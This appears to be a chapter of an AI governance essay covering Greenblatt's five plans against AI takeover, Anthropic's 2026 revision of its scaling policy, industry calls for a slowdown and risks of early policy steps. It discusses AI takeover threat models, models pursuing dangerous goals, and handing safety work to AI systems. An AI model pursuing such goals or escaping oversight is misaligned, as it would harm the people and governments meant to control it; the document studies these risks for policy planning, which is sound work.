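The inspectorate opens after four years if the states take these tasks one at a time, but after two and a half if engineers start on the equipment immediately while officials work on the definition and then the register. The faster schedule requires the states to start paying for the equipment right away, though nobody will use it until the inspectorate opens. A planner who looked only for the easiest step this year would probably begin with the definition and leave the equipment for later.

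Working backwards also shows how easily a long plan can fail. If each of the four tasks has an independent 80% chance of success, the plan has a 41% chance. If engineers also develop a second, unrelated kind of equipment with the same chance of working, there is a 96% chance that at least one kind will work, and the plan's chance rises to 49%. Adding alternatives to a plan can therefore be as useful as improving its parts.

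### From norms to institutions

Dafoe described international cooperation as often beginning with norms, moving on to weak treaties between two countries or within a region, and consolidating in institutions. A norm is a rough shared understanding of which actions are unacceptable and how others will respond to them. Norms can arise without explicit consent, so the two states might come to treat an attack on a data centre as unacceptable without signing anything. But norms are crude and may discourage the wrong thing. A norm against very large training runs could lead to a careful developer being shamed for a large run while a reckless developer's small run is overlooked.

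A treaty can specify what counts as a violation and the consequences, but the parties have to cooperate more closely to write it. An institution adds permanent staff who can rule on unclear cases, check compliance and help with later negotiations. Each stage gives the parties some experience of working together before they attempt the next.

Dafoe wrote that this order is "often" followed, and there are exceptions. The International Atomic Energy Agency came before the treaty that gave it real powers, and the test ban of 1963 worked without any institution. The usual order may also be too slow for AI. If a norm takes five years to form, developers may have changed their training methods twice before governments write it into a treaty.

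Dafoe thought people could prepare for the later stages by governing today's companies well, because the problems overlap so much. The main differences are whose interests count, whether the organisation has to compete for military or economic power, and how much is at stake. A company that decides who may halt a training run is working on a small version of a question a coalition of states would face, and its mistakes do less damage. But it learns little about military competition, which makes the two states' problem so difficult.

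### Greenblatt's five plans

Sequencing usually assumes that cooperation will grow, but planners should also prepare for the possibility that it won't. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans for preventing AI takeover, each for a different level of political will. Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about the most cooperative level.

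| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly |
| B | The United States government | One to three years | Concentrate on safety while the country stays ahead |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months | Spend the lead on alignment, then hand the work over to AI systems quickly |
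| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Get useful safety research out of the AI systems and prepare a handover that may be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Try to increase political will |

The handover in Plans C and D means relying on AI systems to continue the safety work, because people can no longer keep up with it. Greenblatt expects a company with only a few months to do this in a "janky" way, with improvised methods and incomplete checks.

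The letters can be confusing because AI 2040 uses some of them for other strategies. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI 2040's Plan B is to sabotage Chinese projects to gain time, and its Plan D is an open race. It also has a Plan S, a complete shutdown.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This difference reflects a belief that researchers could probably solve alignment with ten years and enough support. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts this, because he thinks people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he also thinks attempting the AI 2040 plan might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Someone who agrees with Soares should value the ten years mainly as a chance for leaders to make that switch.

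### Where effort is worth most

The value of working on a plan is the probability that the world will be at the level of cooperation the plan is meant for, multiplied by how much the work would reduce the risk at that level. In the table, the risks for Plans A and E are Greenblatt's estimates, and the other numbers are invented. The fourth column is based on the assumption that the same team could spend a year preparing for any one of the five levels.

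| Plan | Probability of this level | Risk of takeover | Reduction if the team prepares for it | Expected reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 0.10 points |
| B | 10% | 15% | 3 points | 0.30 points |
| C | 25% | 25% | 4 points | 1.00 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | 5 points | 2.00 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 1 point | 0.20 points |

With these numbers, the team should prepare first for Plan D, then for Plan C. Greenblatt also recommends focusing on these two, and he stresses the role AI companies' leaders and staff would play. Plan E is the most dangerous level, but preparing for it achieves little because nobody at that level would use the team's results.

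Even if the team eliminated the remaining 7% risk under Plan A, overall risk would fall by only 0.35 percentage points, because Plan A has only a 5% chance of happening. The better reason to work on Plan A is to make it more likely. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A reduces overall risk by 0.43 points, so a campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to almost 10% to do as much good as a year's preparation for Plan D. That would be difficult for one team, but a tested inspection device might do it if governments were holding back for lack of one.

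Success at one level can also help at another. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model would help a small team inside a company, and treaty inspectors could use it later. The table undervalues such work by counting it at only one level.

The calculation also covers only the risk of AI takeover. A plan that gives the United States government a three-year lead might make takeover less likely but war with China more likely. Someone equally worried about both would also need an estimate of the risk of war under each plan.

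The ranking depends on politics as well as technology. Plan B would be a better target than Plan D if it were more than two-thirds more likely than Plan D, but in the example it is only a quarter as likely. Small changes in the political climate should therefore not change the team's work, though a large one might. The events of 2026 are evidence of how far and how fast the climate can shift.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

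In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as an unconditional promise to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a race with a reckless and clearly malicious developer. The second allowed it to do so if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct that impression.

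Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic will treat a model as having reached this level if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

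| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders steal or misuse a model | Run ambitious research projects on security | Argue convincingly that even the most powerful states would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| Employees misuse a model | Record all critical development work and search the records for problems | Argue convincingly that nobody inside, including the chief executive, could do so |
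| A model pursues dangerous goals | Test its models' behaviour systematically | Argue convincingly that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

Anthropic's own plans consist mostly of activities, whereas its recommendations specify results. The company could therefore complete every activity in the middle column and still be unable to make the arguments in the last column. It says the recommendations guide its planning and lobbying, but also says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

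Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, the American government had come to put competitiveness and growth before safety. Third, no single company could implement some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the highest of its five levels of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

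The policy also argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Companies face the same assurance game as states.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead in highly capable AI, and the promise ends if it loses that lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors near that level can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

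The promise to match competitors is sensible, but it may rarely take effect. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. And if every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's new risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, could make such waiting less likely if competitors published similar ones, because each company would know more about the others' safeguards.

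Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they note that an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead will not have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

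Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. Keeping both in one document seems wise, because readers can see how far the plans fall short of the recommendations. Karnofsky, who had asked in 2022 how an AI company should write its charter, led the work on the new version of the policy. Anthropic amended it in April 2026 to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, still separates the plans from the recommendations.

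### The calls for a slowdown

Seven months after Anthropic weakened its promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

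Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

Governments moved less than the companies did. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days later, the leading American companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

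US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The direct alerts are similar to the hotline in the earlier example of the two states. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

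On 30 November the companies again called for controls on AI. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also suggested letting the government block a training run or a release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

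Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. A law could exempt small developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. An exemption would weaken the accusation of regulatory capture while leaving some of the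 danger in place.

Amodei also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. If each model helps build its successor and a new one arrives every six months, a 90-day pause would lengthen the cycle to nine months and reduce the number of models in three years from six to four. If faster AI research produced a new model every two months, the same pause would reduce the number from 18 to about seven. A fixed pause therefore slows development more when development is faster, which is probably when people most need the time.

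Besides making proposals, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It moved dozens of engineers to security and safety work, and more than a hundred other employees are to follow. Smaller experiments continued, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress. Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

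The delay is good evidence that a company can pause without having promised to. The old policy's promise would not have guaranteed a pause either, because its exception would have let the company continue. At six weeks, the delay is shorter than the two to nine months of its lead that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a company spends on safety.

The events of 2026 probably shifted some probability from Greenblatt's Plan D to Plan C, and raised the chances of Plans A and B much less. In the invented example, moving 10 percentage points from D to C would reduce the overall risk by 2.5 points. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. This supports Greenblatt's view that company staff matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they would prevail over investors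 during a longer pause.

### Whether a crisis favours prepared plans

*Introducing Plan A* gives Milton Friedman's view of political change as a reason for publishing the plan. Friedman held that major change needs a crisis, and that plans prepared in advance are more likely to be adopted when one comes. The evidence for these two claims differs.

Preparation helped. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first policy. Such frameworks then became a foundation for laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could require companies to publish safety frameworks because several companies had already written them. The proposals in the autumn of 2026 also consisted largely of ideas worked out earlier, such as independent audits and a direct line for reporting accidents.

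The same laws are evidence against the idea that change needs a crisis, because legislators passed them through ordinary politics before the alarm of September 2026. But the laws are modest, and a defender of Friedman could reply that he meant larger changes.

The events of the autumn also suggest that governments in a crisis may choose an easy plan over a good one. AI 2040 had been available since July, with supplements on verification and hidden projects, but governments chose a dialogue and a voluntary accord that required almost nothing of them. Even a plan prepared in advance has to suit the people in power, and Trump did not want to slow American companies down.

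People who accept Friedman's view may answer that the crisis has not come yet, because executives and researchers were alarmed but the president was not. They may well be right, but their claim becomes hard to test if they decide what was a crisis only after seeing how governments responded. They would do better to say in advance what would count as a crisis, as Buterin suggested for warning signs about AI.

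It is also too early to call the response a failure. Congress took about a year after the bombing of Hiroshima to pass its first law on atomic energy. Eleven weeks is a short time for legislation, though AI may advance a lot in that time.

Specialists reacted faster to a narrower scare. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. They already agreed on what counted as a broken standard and who should examine it. AI governance has no comparable agreement, and preparing one before a crisis may be more useful than writing another complete plan.

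A crisis can also lead a government to adopt a bad plan. An accident in an American laboratory might lead to outside audits, or it might lead the government to take over the companies and race in secret. If officials have a detailed plan for the takeover and only a statement of principles for the audits, they may choose the takeover because they know how to start it. Supporters of audits should therefore have the draft law, the budget and the names of possible auditors ready.

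### First steps that block later ones

Simmons warned that an improvement can lead away from a better arrangement. Several steps proposed or taken in 2026 could do this, though most of them could also help.

| First step | How it could help later steps | How it could block them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | People learn to check safety rules on the spot | Companies pick friendly evaluators, and governments see no need for inspectors |
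| A direct line for reporting incidents | Officials get used to sharing bad news | One false report makes both sides stop listening |
| A voluntary accord | Companies practise following common rules | Governments treat it as a reason not to legislate |
| Expensive rules for all developers | Regulators gain staff and experience | The largest companies grow stronger and resist stricter rules |
| A limit based on one measure of ability | Developers agree on how to measure progress | Developers improve their models in ways the measure misses |

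OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of the last kind in November. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he suggested that companies first adopt a common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. The companies would then agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and the latest models score below 0.8.

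A shared measure would help rivals in an assurance game by giving them a clearer idea of what holding back means. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and developers can make a model more capable through better reasoning without changing its perplexity. If a treaty set a perplexity limit, the two states might keep to it for years while their models became far more dangerous. They could avoid this by writing the aim into the treaty and letting a technical committee change the measure.

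A step is more likely to block later ones if it increases the number of parties that must agree to them. Suppose a stricter limit on training runs needs the consent of three parties, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing. The chance that all three agree is 34%. If the first step had also given AI companies a veto in the body that sets the limits, and they had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance would fall to 17%. The companies could instead advise the body without a veto, which would reduce the chance of agreement much less.

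People can also gain a reason to resist a pause without gaining a formal vote on it. The earlier objection to open global investment was that shareholders lose money in a pause, and this now applies to everyone who bought some of the $81.3 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in November. Planners should therefore be careful with steps that attract large investments on the assumption that development will continue at its present speed.

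It also helps to ask what would remain of a step if political will fell again. A joint office might close within a month of a quarrel between the two states. But evaluators who had spent a year inside AI companies would still know how to inspect them, and could work for a company, a national regulator or a later treaty body. Those organizations could also use tested inspection equipment, if somebody keeps the designs and retains the people who understand them.
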